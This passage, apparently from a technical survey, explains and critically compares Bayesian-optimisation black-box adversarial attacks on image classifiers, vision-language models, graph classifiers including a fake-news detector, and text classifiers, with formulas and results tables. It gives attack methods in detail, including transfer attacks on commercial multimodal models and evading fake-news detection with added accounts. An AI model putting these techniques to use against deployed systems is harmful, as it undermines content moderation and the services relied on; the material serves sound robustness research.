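This lets the surrogate learn from partial matches. Suppose there are 12 groups, and two perturbations are identical in six of them and completely different in the other six. The exponential kernel from the worked example multiplies the similarities of the groups together, so one completely different group brings the product close to zero. A sum with equal weights gives a similarity of one half, so a query can inform predictions about every later perturbation that shares part of it.

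The sum also makes the next query easier to choose, because the software can maximise the acquisition function separately in each group and join the results into one perturbation. On CIFAR-10 it solves 12 problems with 49 inputs each instead of a single problem with 588. On ImageNet it solves 27 problems with 256 inputs each.

Nobody knows in advance which inputs belong together, and there are too many possible groupings to try them all. Ru and colleagues drew 20 groupings at random and kept the one that best fit the results. They repeated this every 40 queries.

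A real classifier does not satisfy the assumption exactly, because the effect of changing one patch of an image depends on the other patches. But a few hundred queries are too few to learn all those interactions, and a simplified model can still usefully guide the search.

### Choosing the size of the small perturbation

A very small grid may contain no adversarial example, while a large one slows the search. Ru and colleagues tested seven grid sizes, from 6 by 6 to 18 by 18 pixels, on five CIFAR-10 images, and the size with the highest success rate differed between images. Even for one aeroplane image, 8 by 8 needed the fewest queries for two target classes, but other sizes did better for two others.

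They let the surrogate choose, using the marginal likelihood, which is the probability density that a model assigns to the results actually observed. For n results y and kernel matrix K, with a prior mean of zero, its logarithm is

log p(y) = −½ yᵀ K⁻¹ y − ½ log |K| − (n/2) log 2π

The first term is higher when the results fit the pattern implied by the kernel. The second, where |K| is the determinant of K, penalises models flexible enough to fit almost anything. The third is the same for every model, so the comparison depends on the balance between fit and flexibility.

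The attack keeps every full-size perturbation it has tried, together with its result. To compare grid sizes, it shrinks these perturbations to each size, fits a Gaussian process and computes the marginal likelihood. If every size is equally plausible beforehand, the size with the highest marginal likelihood is the most probable by Bayes' rule. The comparison reuses old results, so it takes computing time but no extra queries. In their main experiments, Ru and colleagues tested this automatic choice only with an ordinary Gaussian process, and the additive surrogate only with a fixed grid size.

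### Results when the target returns scores

Ru and colleagues picked 50 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 that the target model classified correctly. They attacked each image nine times, once for every wrong class, for a total of 450 targeted attacks per data set. For ImageNet, they attacked 50 images with one random target class each. The l-infinity bound was 0.3 on MNIST and 0.05 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

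They compared their attack with three others. GenAttack keeps a population of perturbations and breeds new ones from the most successful, while ZOO and its successor AutoZOOM use queries to estimate the gradient. The table gives attack success rates.

| Attack | MNIST, 1,000 queries | CIFAR-10, 1,000 queries | ImageNet, 2,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, additive surrogate | 97% | 87% | 60% |
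| Bayesian, automatic grid size | 98% | 87% | 32% |
| GenAttack | 92% | 68% | 12% |
| AutoZOOM | 99% | 38% | 2% |
| ZOO | 1% | 4% | 0% |

On MNIST, the Bayesian attacks succeeded in fewer queries than AutoZOOM, with a median of 46 for the additive version and 229 for AutoZOOM. They did not succeed more often, but AutoZOOM had a slight advantage because it could exceed the bound at some pixels.

The gap was widest on ImageNet, where the evidence was also most limited. The additive attack succeeded in 30 of 50 attempts (60%) and GenAttack in six (12%), with rough 95% confidence intervals of 46% to 72% and 6% to 24%. The intervals don't overlap, so the additive attack was clearly better in this test, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. Successful attacks needed similar numbers of queries, with medians of 1,247 and 1,354, so the benefit was that more attacks succeeded within the query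 budget.

Ru and colleagues then let the rival attacks run past the query budget. On ImageNet, GenAttack reached 60% after 4,711 queries and AutoZOOM after 19,451, compared with 1,985 for the additive attack. On CIFAR-10, the rival attacks needed about four to six times as many queries as the additive attack to reach 87%. In terms of the inequality for marginal risk, Bayesian optimisation made a difference to an attacker who could make 2,000 queries per image but not 5,000.

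The changes to plain Bayesian optimisation seem to have greatly reduced the number of queries needed. On CIFAR-10, Ru and colleagues' successful attacks with the additive surrogate took 222 queries on average, less than a tenth of what Suwandi and Yin measured for plain Bayesian optimisation in full pixel space. Ru and colleagues also had the harder task, with a specified target class and a perturbation bound a quarter as large. The ratio is only indicative, because the networks differed and the 222 average excludes failed attacks. Finding out how much of the gain came from the smaller search space rather than the surrogate requires comparisons in which every method searches the same space.

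The attack is slower to run than most alternatives because it fits Gaussian processes, and the gap grows as queries accumulate. Ru and colleagues recommend it only when the expense or detection risk of querying the target far outweighs the expense of the attacker's own computing.

### When the target returns only a label

A service can hide the scores that these attacks use as their objective. Co considered this a possible defence and thought a Bayesian attack would be nearly impossible without scores. Shukla and colleagues showed in 2021 that it was possible, even with 1,000 queries or fewer.

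They used two kinds of small search space, each suited to one norm. For l-infinity attacks, they searched over low-resolution perturbations and enlarged them by copying each value to a block of pixels. Copying doesn't change the largest absolute value, so the full-size perturbation has the same l-infinity norm as the small one.

The l2 attacks used the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Slow waves describe broad patches of light and dark, and fast ones describe fine texture. The search set the strengths of the slowest waves, left the others at zero and converted the result back into an image. With suitable scaling this conversion preserves the l2 norm, so the search could again enforce the bound in the small space. It typically set a few hundred numbers. The largest low-resolution grid, 18 by 18 in three colours, had 972, compared with 150,528 for a colour image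 of 224 by 224 pixels.

The hard-label objective stays at −1 until the attack succeeds, so the surrogate never receives any other value. This has a curious effect on the choice of queries. The constant mean that best fits such data is −1, and with that mean the surrogate predicts −1 everywhere. The best result so far, b, is also −1, so μ(δ) − b is zero and expected improvement shrinks to

EI(δ) = σ(δ) φ(0) ≈ 0.4 σ(δ)

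The search therefore always goes where the surrogate is most uncertain. That uncertainty depends on where earlier queries were made, so the attack in effect tries the perturbation least like those already tried. Shukla and colleagues similarly explain that the surrogate keeps the search from returning to areas near earlier queries. The attack spreads its queries evenly over a space where adversarial examples are fairly common until it finds one.

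Shukla and colleagues' attack beat the hard-label attacks they compared it with. They sampled 1,000 images from each data set and excluded those that the target already misclassified. The table shows their untargeted l-infinity attacks with a budget of 1,000 queries. The first three rows are networks trained on ImageNet, and the averages cover only successful attacks.

| Target | Bayesian attack: success | Average queries | Sign-OPT: success | Average queries |
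|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67.5% | 46 | 10.3% | 660 |
| Inception-v3 | 44.3% | 72 | 7.5% | 706 |
| VGG-16 | 78.5% | 34 | 15.9% | 667 |
| CIFAR-10 network | 70.4% | 76 | 31.9% | 679 |
| MNIST network | 90.4% | 28 | 7.0% | 682 |

The average of 46 queries for ResNet-50 is for successful attacks only. Each failed attack used all 1,000 queries, and about a third of attacks failed. If every query had a 1 in 46 chance of success on every image, almost no attacks would have failed, so the attack worked quickly on most images and hardly at all on the rest.

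*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a broader study, ran many query-based attacks on the same photographs and found similar variation among them. On some images, every attack failed or needed a very large number of queries. These images tended to lie far from the decision boundary, the surface in the space of images where the model's label changes.

Sign-OPT's success rates are low partly because hard-label attacks of its family are designed to find the direction in which the decision boundary is nearest. They usually start from a large perturbation that already fools the model and use their queries to shrink it. After 1,000 queries, the perturbation is often still too large to count as a success. The Bayesian attack starts inside the bound and looks for any point that fools the model, which works much better with few queries. Shukla and colleagues acknowledge that existing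 attacks could come close to the Bayesian attack's success rate with 50,000 to 100,000 queries or more.

The advantage was also much smaller under the l2 norm. Against ResNet-50 with a bound of 20, the Bayesian attack succeeded on 66.7% of images and Sign-OPT on 43.5%. With a bound of 5, the rates were 20.1% and 13.7%. Targeted attacks were harder too. On CIFAR-10, with the l-infinity bound doubled to 0.1, the Bayesian attack reached the chosen label in 48.9% of cases, compared with only 3.5% for Sign-OPT.

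The most important omission from the comparison is RayS, a 2020 hard-label attack that tries a discrete set of directions and is designed for the l-infinity norm. Shukla and colleagues describe it in their survey of earlier work but leave it out of their l-infinity experiments. Their results therefore show that the Bayesian attack beat Sign-OPT when few queries were allowed, but do not establish that it was the best hard-label attack available.

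### How recent benchmarks rank these attacks

Zheng and colleagues compared 29 query-based attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in the May 2025 version of their benchmark. None of the attacks they name as leaders uses Bayesian optimisation. With scores, the best was MCG, and PRGF came close. With labels only, the best was CISA. All three also use a substitute model, which the attacker controls and can examine freely, to guess how the target will respond. P-BO, a later Bayesian attack, borrows the same idea. (The benchmark also praises something called "Bayesian attack", but this is an unrelated method that creates variants of a substitute model and doesn't query the target while searching.)

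Among attacks based on random search, RayS performed best with labels only and Square Attack performed best with scores. Because RayS ranked high, its absence from the 2021 comparison looks more serious. In the benchmark's tests against defended models, Sign-OPT often failed to fool the target on even one image, while RayS succeeded more than 70% of the time.

Square Attack is a useful baseline for Bayesian attacks because it uses no surrogate model. *RobustBlack* (2024) describes how it picks a square at a random position in the image and shifts the pixels inside by the maximum the bound allows. The attack keeps the change if the scores show that it helped, and otherwise discards it and tries another. *Superpixel Attack* (2025) notes that Square Attack achieves high success rates despite relying on random sampling, and that it is part of AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks for testing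 how robust a model is.

Recent papers agree that Square Attack nearly always succeeds against ordinary ImageNet classifiers if it has enough queries:

- *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025) lists a 99.8% success rate and an average of 401 queries for untargeted attacks with an l-infinity norm of 0.05.
- *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) reports failure rates between 0% and 0.3%.
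- *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025) reports 100% success on 100 images, but with an average of 2,209 queries and larger perturbations than its own method produced.

The averages of 401 and 2,209 are for the same attack on the same collection of photographs. Query counts from different papers are a poor basis for ranking attacks, because the images, target models, objectives and stopping rules all differ. The figures of 99.8% and 60% don't show that Square Attack is better than the attack by Ru and colleagues, who aimed for a specific wrong label and stopped at 2,000 queries. *RobustBlack* warns that random search may be inefficient for targeted attacks, so a surrogate may help more there. Square Attack's results also don't apply to a service that hides its scores.

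Still, these results narrow when an attacker would want Bayesian optimisation. An attacker who can see scores, will accept any wrong label and can make a few thousand queries per image has a simpler attack that almost always works. A surrogate is more likely to justify its added complexity when the attacker can make only a few hundred queries or needs a particular label.

Bayesian attacks have also improved since 2021. Suwandi and Yin's method uses the surrogate to estimate the slope around the current perturbation. In their 2026 experiment, it needed an average of 216 queries on MNIST and 341 on CIFAR-10. The next best method, also a Bayesian one that estimates slopes, needed 719 and 1,123. Their bound on CIFAR-10 was 0.2, four times the one Ru and colleagues used, which made these attacks considerably easier. The comparison included random search and seven other Bayesian methods, but not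 Square Attack or any attack that uses a substitute model.

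## Using a substitute model or inferred gradients to save queries

The Bayesian attacks described so far use a surrogate with a constant prior mean, so all their information about the target has to come from queries. An attacker can use fewer queries by starting from a similar model whose internals they can inspect, or by inferring the objective's gradient from past results.

### Transfer between models

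A perturbation that fools one network often fools another, so an attacker can download an open model, use its gradients to build an adversarial example, and submit it to the target. This attack needs only one query, so query limits do little to stop it.

How often a transferred attack works depends on the substitute models. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack on commercial language models that accept images. The attack alters an image to make the model describe a different, chosen image, without changing any pixel value by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. The substitutes were three open image encoders, networks that turn a picture into numbers for other models to use. The attack succeeded on 44.5% of 1,000 image pairs against GPT-5.4, 50.8% against Gemini 3 Flash and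 76.8% against Claude Opus 4.6. With a single encoder as the substitute, the rates were 6%, 14% and 23%. Having the models reason before answering made little difference, probably because the attack corrupts the model's encoding of the image before any reasoning starts. Newer models have since replaced all three.

*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Against GPT-4o, the attack's success rate rose from 13–16% with one substitute model to 41% with two, but only to 45% with four. In a preliminary test, the attack succeeded 82% of the time on an encoder from the family it was built around and 39% of the time on an unrelated one.

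If a pure transfer attack fails, the attacker can try another perturbation, but the method does not use the target's response to choose it.

### A substitute model as the prior mean

*Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior* (Cheng, Miao and colleagues, 2024) combines transfer with Bayesian optimisation in an attack called P-BO. P-BO uses the substitute's predictions over the whole permitted region, whereas earlier hybrids such as PRGF used the substitute's gradient, which describes the objective only near the current image.

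Let f(x) be the attack objective for an altered image x, computed from the target's scores, and let f′(x) be the same objective computed from the substitute's scores. The attacker can evaluate f′ anywhere without a query. P-BO makes f′ the prior mean of the Gaussian process, and the prediction after n queries becomes

μ(x) = f′(x) + k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (y − y′)

Here y holds the target's results and y′ the substitute's values at the same points. The formula for the variance doesn't change. The method is the same as fitting an ordinary zero-mean Gaussian process to the difference f − f′ and then adding f′ back, so queries are needed only to learn where the two models disagree. If they agreed everywhere, the surrogate would predict the target perfectly before the first query.

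In the worked example, a test at x = 0 returned 1, and the surrogate predicted 0.14 at x = 2. If a substitute model gives 0.8 at x = 0 and 1.5 at x = 2, the new prediction at x = 2 is 1.5 + 0.14 × (1 − 0.8), or about 1.53. The standard deviation is still 0.99, so the upper confidence bound there rises from 2.12 to 3.51. The search therefore tests x = 2 much sooner, which helps only if the substitute is right about that point.

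Saving queries this way takes extra computing time. Cheng and colleagues take 50 gradient steps to choose each query, running the substitute network at every step.

### Why a poor substitute slows the search

Cheng and colleagues prove a bound on regret, the gap between the best possible value of f and the value at the point queried. If R_T is the total regret over T queries, the best query so far falls short of the optimum by at most R_T / T. For a search that uses the upper confidence bound,

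R_T ≤ ‖f − f′‖ √( 8 T γ_T / log(1 + 1/s²) )

Here ‖·‖ is the kernel's norm, which is larger for functions that vary more or are rougher. γ_T is the most information that T queries could give about a function under that kernel, and s² is the noise variance the model assumes. Neither depends on the substitute, which affects the bound only through ‖f − f′‖. Without a substitute, the bound uses ‖f‖ instead, so a substitute improves the bound if ‖f − f′‖ is smaller than ‖f‖.

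A substitute must be fairly similar to the target model to help. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a linear target, f(x) = w · x, and a linear substitute, f′(x) = w′ · x, where w and w′ are vectors of length 1. For a kernel that depends only on distance, the substitute helps only if w − w′ is shorter than w. This requires w · w′ to be more than ½, or an angle of less than 60 degrees between the vectors. Two random directions in a space with 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, are almost exactly at right angles. Their difference has a length of about √2, so an unrelated substitute makes the bound about 41% worse.

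A substitute that points in roughly the right direction can still harm the search if the search relies on it too much. Scaling the substitute by a weight λ, so that the prior mean is λf′, corrects for this. In the linear example, the best weight is w · w′, which leaves a difference of length √(1 − (w · w′)²). The table gives the length of the difference at full weight (λ = 1) and at the best weight. With no substitute, the length is 1.

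| w · w′ | Full weight (λ = 1) | Best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.18 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

With the right weight, a substitute model never worsens the bound. The weight matters most when the substitute is weak and hardly matters when it is very good.

The bound is more useful for understanding the design than for predicting query counts. It assumes that both objectives have a finite norm under the kernel, which nobody can check for a commercial classifier. It also requires the weight on uncertainty, κ, to equal ‖f − f′‖, which the attacker doesn't know. Cheng and colleagues set κ to 3 in their experiments.

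### Fitting the weight from the queries

The best λ depends on f, so the attacker has to estimate it. Cheng and colleagues choose the λ with the highest marginal likelihood, together with the kernel's other settings. For a fixed kernel the answer has a simple form:

λ = (y′ᵀ K⁻¹ y) / (y′ᵀ K⁻¹ y′)

This is the slope of a regression of the target's results on the substitute's, adjusted for the overlap in information between nearby queries. Before fitting, the method rescales both sets of results to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, because two networks may produce losses of very different sizes.

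The estimate is rough at first, since the attack starts with only 10 random queries, but it varies with the quality of the substitute. By the fifth step after the random queries, λ was about 0.8 on CIFAR-10 and about 0.4 on ImageNet. It was lowest for a vision transformer, whose architecture differs from the convolutional substitute's.

A similar problem arises when the target returns only a label. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) estimates the gradient of the distance to the decision boundary by combining random directions with directions from one or more substitutes. The better of its two methods doesn't use Bayesian optimisation, but it too avoids relying too heavily on a substitute, by weighting each substitute's direction according to how well it matches the target.

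### P-BO on image classifiers

The P-BO results date from 2024, when the target networks were already old. Cheng and colleagues ran untargeted attacks using the target's scores on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with an l-infinity bound of 8/255 (about 0.031) and a budget of 1,000 queries. Against three undefended networks, P-BO with the fitted weight succeeded every time, in 14 to 19 queries on average. Plain Bayesian optimisation succeeded on at least 99.6% of images but needed 81 to 93 queries, and PRGF needed 49 to 76 with slightly lower success. P-BO did far worse against networks trained to resist attacks.

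P-BO's median was 11 queries, including the 10 random ones, so for at least half of the images the attack had succeeded by the first query the surrogate chose. The surrogate had only the 10 random queries to learn from at that point, so these early successes must have been due mostly to transfer from the substitute model. Fixing λ at 1 gave almost the same results, as we would expect from the linear example if the substitute is good.

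The benefit of the combination is clearer in targeted attacks on CIFAR-10. In 900 attempts per network, P-BO produced the chosen label 97% to 99% of the time, with averages of 33 to 55 queries. Plain Bayesian optimisation succeeded in 74% to 83% of attempts, with averages above 220 queries.

The choice of substitute mattered when it differed greatly from the target. Two other ordinary networks worked about as well as the original substitute. But when the substitute was a network trained to resist attacks, P-BO needed 59 to 66 queries against the same undefended targets, losing most of the savings from using a substitute.

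On ImageNet, where models resemble each other less, full weight substantially lowered the success rate. The table gives success rates on 1,000 images, again with 1,000 queries per image.

| Target | Substitute at full weight | No substitute | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 60.8% | 89.2% | 91.4% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 78.7% | 97.8% | 98.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 43.9% | 77.5% | 83.6% |

Much of the fitted weight's benefit here comes from avoiding the losses in the first column. Its gain over using no substitute is modest, and it shrinks further when both methods search a smaller space. On Inception-v3, reducing the search space raised the success rate of plain Bayesian optimisation from 89.2% to 94.1%, and adding the substitute raised it only to 94.4%. The substitute also cut the average number of queries from 104 to 81, but those averages leave out failures. Counting each failure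 as 1,000 queries gives averages of about 157 and 133, a saving of 16% instead of 22%.

Cheng and colleagues also tested the attack without the Gaussian process, repeating transfer attacks until one worked or the budget ran out. Against Inception-v3, this succeeded on 39.8% of images, usually within two queries, while the full attack succeeded on 94.4%. Transfer alone therefore works almost immediately on the easy images, but the attack needs feedback from the target for the rest.

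### P-BO on vision-language models

The last targets were three open models that describe images in words, InstructBLIP, mPLUG-Owl and VPGTrans. A fourth, MiniGPT-4, was the substitute. All four date from 2023, and current models are far more capable. For each of 120 images, the attack was meant to remove the main object from the model's caption. The objective was based on the probability the model gave to the word for that object, and the bound was 16/255.

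| Target | Plain Bayesian optimisation: success | Average queries | P-BO, fitted weight: success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 68.3% | 96 | 95.8% | 13 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 79.2% | 58 | 90.8% | 27 |
| VPGTrans | 45.8% | 84 | 96.7% | 24 |

The substitute helped much more here than on ImageNet. However, the attack needed word probabilities, and Yuan and colleagues assume that an attacker gets only text from a commercial service. Against such a service, P-BO would need a different objective, such as the similarity between two captions. But the 2026 transfer results suggest that open encoders still provide useful information about commercial models, which P-BO depends on.

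In the inequality for marginal risk, a good substitute sharply reduces the number of tests but raises the set-up cost F, because the attacker has to find or train the substitute. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that malicious users could use their method to attack real systems. They released the code and left developing more robust models to future work.

### Inferring the gradient from queries

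An attacker without a good substitute model can still get more out of each query by inferring gradients. A Gaussian process over a function's values implies one over its gradients. The slope between two nearby points is the difference between their values divided by the distance between them, so if the values are jointly normal, the slope is normal too. Letting the distance shrink to zero gives a normal distribution for the gradient without the attacker having to measure any gradients.

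In the worked example, tests at 0 and 1 returned 1 and 1.4. The surrogate then estimates the slope at x = 0.5 as 0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Before any test, the slope had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. After two well-placed tests, it is almost certain that the function increases at that point, although the surrogate's predictions for distant inputs are still uncertain.

*Local policy search with Bayesian optimization* (Müller, von Rohr and Trimpe, 2021) built a search called GIBO on this idea. It spends a few queries near the current point to sharpen the gradient estimate, takes a step along the expected gradient, and repeats. Nguyen, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Local Bayesian optimization via maximizing probability of descent*, pointed out that the expected gradient can be a poor guide when some of its components are much more uncertain than others. For a search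 that tries to lower f, let the slope in direction v have mean m and standard deviation s. The probability that f falls in that direction is

P(descent) = Φ(−m / s)

MPD moves in the direction where this probability is highest, which can be almost at right angles to the expected gradient.

Suwandi and Yin object that this rule ignores how far f is likely to fall. Suppose that the slope has mean −2 and standard deviation 1 in one direction, and mean −0.2 and standard deviation 0.1 in another. The probability of descent is 0.977 in both. If f does fall, the expected decrease per unit of distance is 2.05 in the steep direction and 0.21 in the shallow one. Their method, GRAPE, picks the direction with the largest expected decrease given descent:

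score(v) = s φ(m/s) / Φ(−m/s) − m

The score is not multiplied by the probability of descent, so it can favour a slope that is probably uphill. A slope with mean +0.5 and standard deviation 1 has only a 31% chance of being downhill, but it scores 0.64. A slope with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 0.1 is almost certainly downhill but scores 0.50, so GRAPE would choose the first. Weighting by probability, as expected improvement does, would change the scores to 0.20 and 0.50 and favour the second.

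The sharpening stage limits this problem because the score approaches the plain expected decrease as uncertainty shrinks. GRAPE first makes five queries, each time picking the one of 100 random candidates that most reduces the total variance of the gradient estimate. It can calculate that reduction in advance because, for a fixed kernel, uncertainty depends only on where the queries are. Then it takes up to 30 steps, testing each new point and updating the surrogate before the next.

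### What the GRAPE experiments measured

Suwandi and Yin report an average 5.4-fold speedup on adversarial attacks. This figure matches the mean of 16 ratios, one for each of eight rival methods on each of two data sets. Excluding random search, the mean is 4.9, and the ratio against the closest rival is 3.3. The table gives the average number of queries for the methods that search locally.

| Method | How it moves | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
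|---|---|---|---|
| TuRBO | Searches regions that grow after success and shrink after failure | 1,143 | 1,239 |
| GIBO | Follows the expected gradient | 981 | 1,613 |
| MinUCB | Minimises a confidence bound near the current point | 891 | 1,449 |
| MPD | Takes the direction most likely to descend | 827 | 1,338 |
| NeST-BO | Estimates curvature as well as slope | 719 | 1,123 |
| GRAPE | Takes the largest expected decrease given descent | 216 | 341 |

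The attacks used logits, the raw scores that a classifier computes before converting them to probabilities. Each average covers 10 runs, and a failed attack counts as the full budget of 2,000 queries on MNIST or 4,000 on CIFAR-10. At least one entry doesn't fit that description. Random search on MNIST has a reported mean of 1,971 queries and a standard deviation of 498, but query counts capped at 2,000 with that mean can't have a standard deviation much above 250.

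Some of the advantage over MPD also comes from step size. GRAPE's steps were a tenth of the width of the permitted region, and MPD's were a hundredth. With MPD's step size, GRAPE needed 392 queries on MNIST, so the improvement at equal step sizes was about 2.1-fold instead of 3.8-fold. Sharpening the gradient estimate also helped GRAPE. Replacing those five queries with random ones raised the average number of queries needed from 216 to 371.

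The baselines raise a more serious doubt. Suwandi and Yin's plain Bayesian optimisation needed 2,563 queries on CIFAR-10 with a bound of 0.2. Cheng and colleagues' version needed only 81 to 93 with a bound less than a sixth as large, which should have made the task much harder. The target networks differed, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap of about thirty times. Differences in implementation may matter more. For example, Cheng and colleagues' 50 gradient steps can move a pixel across its whole permitted range, so their queries may have used the bound more fully.

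If so, the 5.4-fold figure compares GRAPE with weak versions of competing attacks, and a well-implemented plain attack might beat GRAPE. The same doubt applies to the earlier comparison between Ru and colleagues' additive surrogate and Suwandi and Yin's plain search, which probably overstated the additive surrogate's contribution. Nobody has yet published a test of GRAPE and P-BO on the same targets with the same bound.

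## Attacks on graphs, text, road scenes and language models

An image attack can treat a perturbation as a list of bounded numbers. Nearby lists usually get similar scores, so a kernel based on distance works reasonably well. Sentences lack this structure because there is no halfway point between "clean" and "tidy", and changing one word can reverse the meaning. To attack other kinds of model, researchers have had to reconsider which edits to allow, how the surrogate should measure similarity, and what quantity the search should maximise.

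| Target | What the attacker changes | When the surrogate treats two inputs as similar | What the search raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph classifier | Links between nodes, or new nodes | They contain the same local patterns | Best wrong score minus correct score |
| Text or protein classifier | Words or amino acids, from lists of substitutes | They agree at the positions that matter | Best wrong score minus correct score |
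| Simulated car | Position, angle and spacing of painted lines | Their settings are close | Change in steering |
| Chatbot | Choice and wording of a message | Their sentence embeddings are close | Offensiveness of the reply, minus repetition |
| Reasoning model | A short string added to a question | Their token embeddings are close | An indirect measure of answer length |

The graph and text attacks use the surrogate to compare many candidate edits, because the edits are discrete and the attacks cannot take ordinary gradient steps on the acquisition function.

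### Graphs

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. A molecule is a graph of atoms and bonds, and a discussion on social media is a graph of accounts and replies. A graph classifier gives the whole graph one label, for example to predict whether a molecule inhibits HIV replication or a discussion is spreading fake news.

Wan, Kenlay and colleagues (2021) presented GRABNEL in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation*. They believed it was the first attack to use Bayesian optimisation against graph models. GRABNEL needs soft-label access, meaning the attacker can see the model's score for each class. It maximises the logarithm of the highest wrong-class score minus the logarithm of the correct-class score.

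The basic edit is a flip, which adds a missing edge between two nodes or deletes an existing one. A graph with 100 nodes has 4,950 pairs of nodes, so there are about 25 quadrillion ways to flip five of them. GRABNEL avoids searching all these combinations by choosing one flip at a time. It uses part of the query budget to test graphs that differ from the original by a single flip. If none of them fools the classifier, it keeps the flip that raised the objective most and searches for another to add to it. The attack can miss pairs of flips that work only in combination, but it changes few edges because it tries a second flip only after failing with one. It can also undo an earlier flip.

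The surrogate compares graphs by counting neighbourhood patterns. Every node starts with a label, such as the type of atom. In each round, the method gives every node a new label that encodes its old label and those of its neighbours, so after two rounds a node's label describes its surroundings up to two steps away. The method then counts how often each label occurs. For example, if three identical nodes are connected in a row, after one round the two end nodes have the label "one neighbour" and the middle node has the label "two neighbours", so the counts are (2, 1). Connecting the two ends makes a triangle, in which every node has two neighbours, and the counts become (0, 3).

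A linear regression predicts the objective from these counts:

objective ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α_Dφ_D

Here φᵢ is the number of times pattern i occurs and αᵢ is its weight. There may be far more patterns than queries, so ordinary regression would fit noise. Wan and colleagues gave each weight a normal prior centred on zero with its own variance, and fitted the variances to the results. A pattern that doesn't help predict the objective gets a variance near zero, which keeps its weight near zero. The regression gives a mean and an uncertainty for each new graph, as a Gaussian process does, but its computing time grows only linearly with the number of queries.

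A genetic algorithm chooses the next query by repeatedly mutating the most promising graphs and scoring the results with the surrogate. Each mutation keeps one end of a flipped edge and moves the other, on the assumption that if changing one of a node's edges helped, changing another may help too.

Wan and colleagues set generous limits in their main experiments. For a graph with n nodes, they allowed 0.03n² flips and 40 queries per allowed flip, up to a total of 20,000 queries. A 20-node graph could therefore have 12 flips, or about 6% of its node pairs, and 480 queries. A 100-node graph could have 300 flips and 12,000 queries.

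The attack cut the accuracy of a graph convolutional network, a standard design, from 72% to 11% on a data set of proteins and from 80% to 35% on networks of scientific collaborators. On a data set about films, accuracy started at only 51% and fell to 45%. The protein graphs were easy to attack, since random search also cut accuracy to 19%. The accuracy of Graph U-Net, a more elaborate classifier, fell less on the proteins, from 79% to 59%.

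The same approach worked with other kinds of edit. In one test, the target model classified handwritten digits that had been turned into graphs of about 75 patches. The edge between each pair of patches was weighted by the distance between them, and the attack swapped pairs of weights instead of flipping edges. The classifier was about 95% accurate, but a few swaps were usually enough to fool it, even when the attack had to produce a specific wrong digit.

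### The fake-news test

Wan and colleagues also attacked a fake-news detector trained on Twitter discussions. Each node was an account, with features such as its age and number of followers, and each edge was a reply or retweet. They assumed an attacker can't alter other people's accounts or posts, so the attack could only add accounts and connect them to the discussion. The number of new accounts could be at most 5% of the original number, and no new account could have more connections than the average existing account. The new accounts' features resembled those of a new user.

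Within these limits, the attack reduced the detector's effectiveness by a third. Random search also did reasonably well, because most discussions were small enough for it to try nearly every option. The added accounts almost never replied to the original tweet. They were connected to accounts at the edge of the discussion instead, which suggests that a detector should not ignore the least connected participants.

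The test assumes a lot of access, because the attacker needs the detector's score after each change and a platform has no reason to publish it. On a live platform, a query would also mean creating accounts and posting from them, and a failed attempt would leave visible traces. The result is more worrying for an operator whose detector can be downloaded or used through a paid interface, because an attacker could run the search away from the platform and post only the final version.

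Wan and colleagues warned that bad actors might use their method on real systems such as fake-news detectors. They described the experiment as a proof of concept, judged that the benefit of raising awareness largely outweighed the risk, and released the code. Unlike the general remarks in most optimisation papers, their statement includes a specific target and a plausible attacker, but it includes no safeguard. They left tests of defences to future work.

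### Text and proteins

An attack on a text classifier usually replaces words with synonyms to change the label while keeping the message the same for a human reader. Earlier methods were mostly greedy. They ranked the words by importance once, then replaced each word at most once in that order. In a 20-word text with five options for each word, including the original, such a method can examine at most 81 of the about 95 trillion possible combinations.

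Lee, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data*, used Bayesian optimisation to search the combinations. Their kernel compares two texts w and w′ one position at a time:

k(w, w′) = s² × the product, over all positions i where the texts differ, of exp(−1/βᵢ)

Here s² sets the overall scale and βᵢ is the length scale for position i. If βᵢ is 10, a different word there multiplies the similarity by 0.90, so the position hardly matters. If βᵢ is 0.5, a different word multiplies the similarity by 0.14. The attack fits the length scales to the results so far, so its estimate of which words matter improves with each query. The kernel records only whether two words match, not what they mean, so the lists of synonyms have to keep the message intact.

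Long texts create too many combinations to search and too many past results to process. Lee and colleagues split the text into blocks of consecutive words and searched one block at a time, starting with the most important. At first, a block's importance is the change in the objective after deleting it. In later passes, it is the sum of 1/βᵢ over the block. The search of each block uses only results from earlier searches of that block, because its words stayed the same while other blocks were searched. The method also drops past texts that closely resemble others.

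Once the attack finds a text that fools the classifier, it keeps searching for one with fewer changed words. This second stage raised the average number of queries from 124 to 217 against a BERT news classifier, a standard target at the time.

The table shows results against BERT from the main experiments. Within each row, both attacks use the same synonym lists. The average number of queries includes failed attacks, while the share of words changed covers only successful ones.

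| Texts and synonym lists | Rival: success | Words changed | Queries | Bayesian: success | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, WordNet | 57.1% | 18.3% | 367 | 77.4% | 17.8% | 217 |
| News, word embeddings | 84.7% | 24.9% | 346 | 96.0% | 18.9% | 154 |
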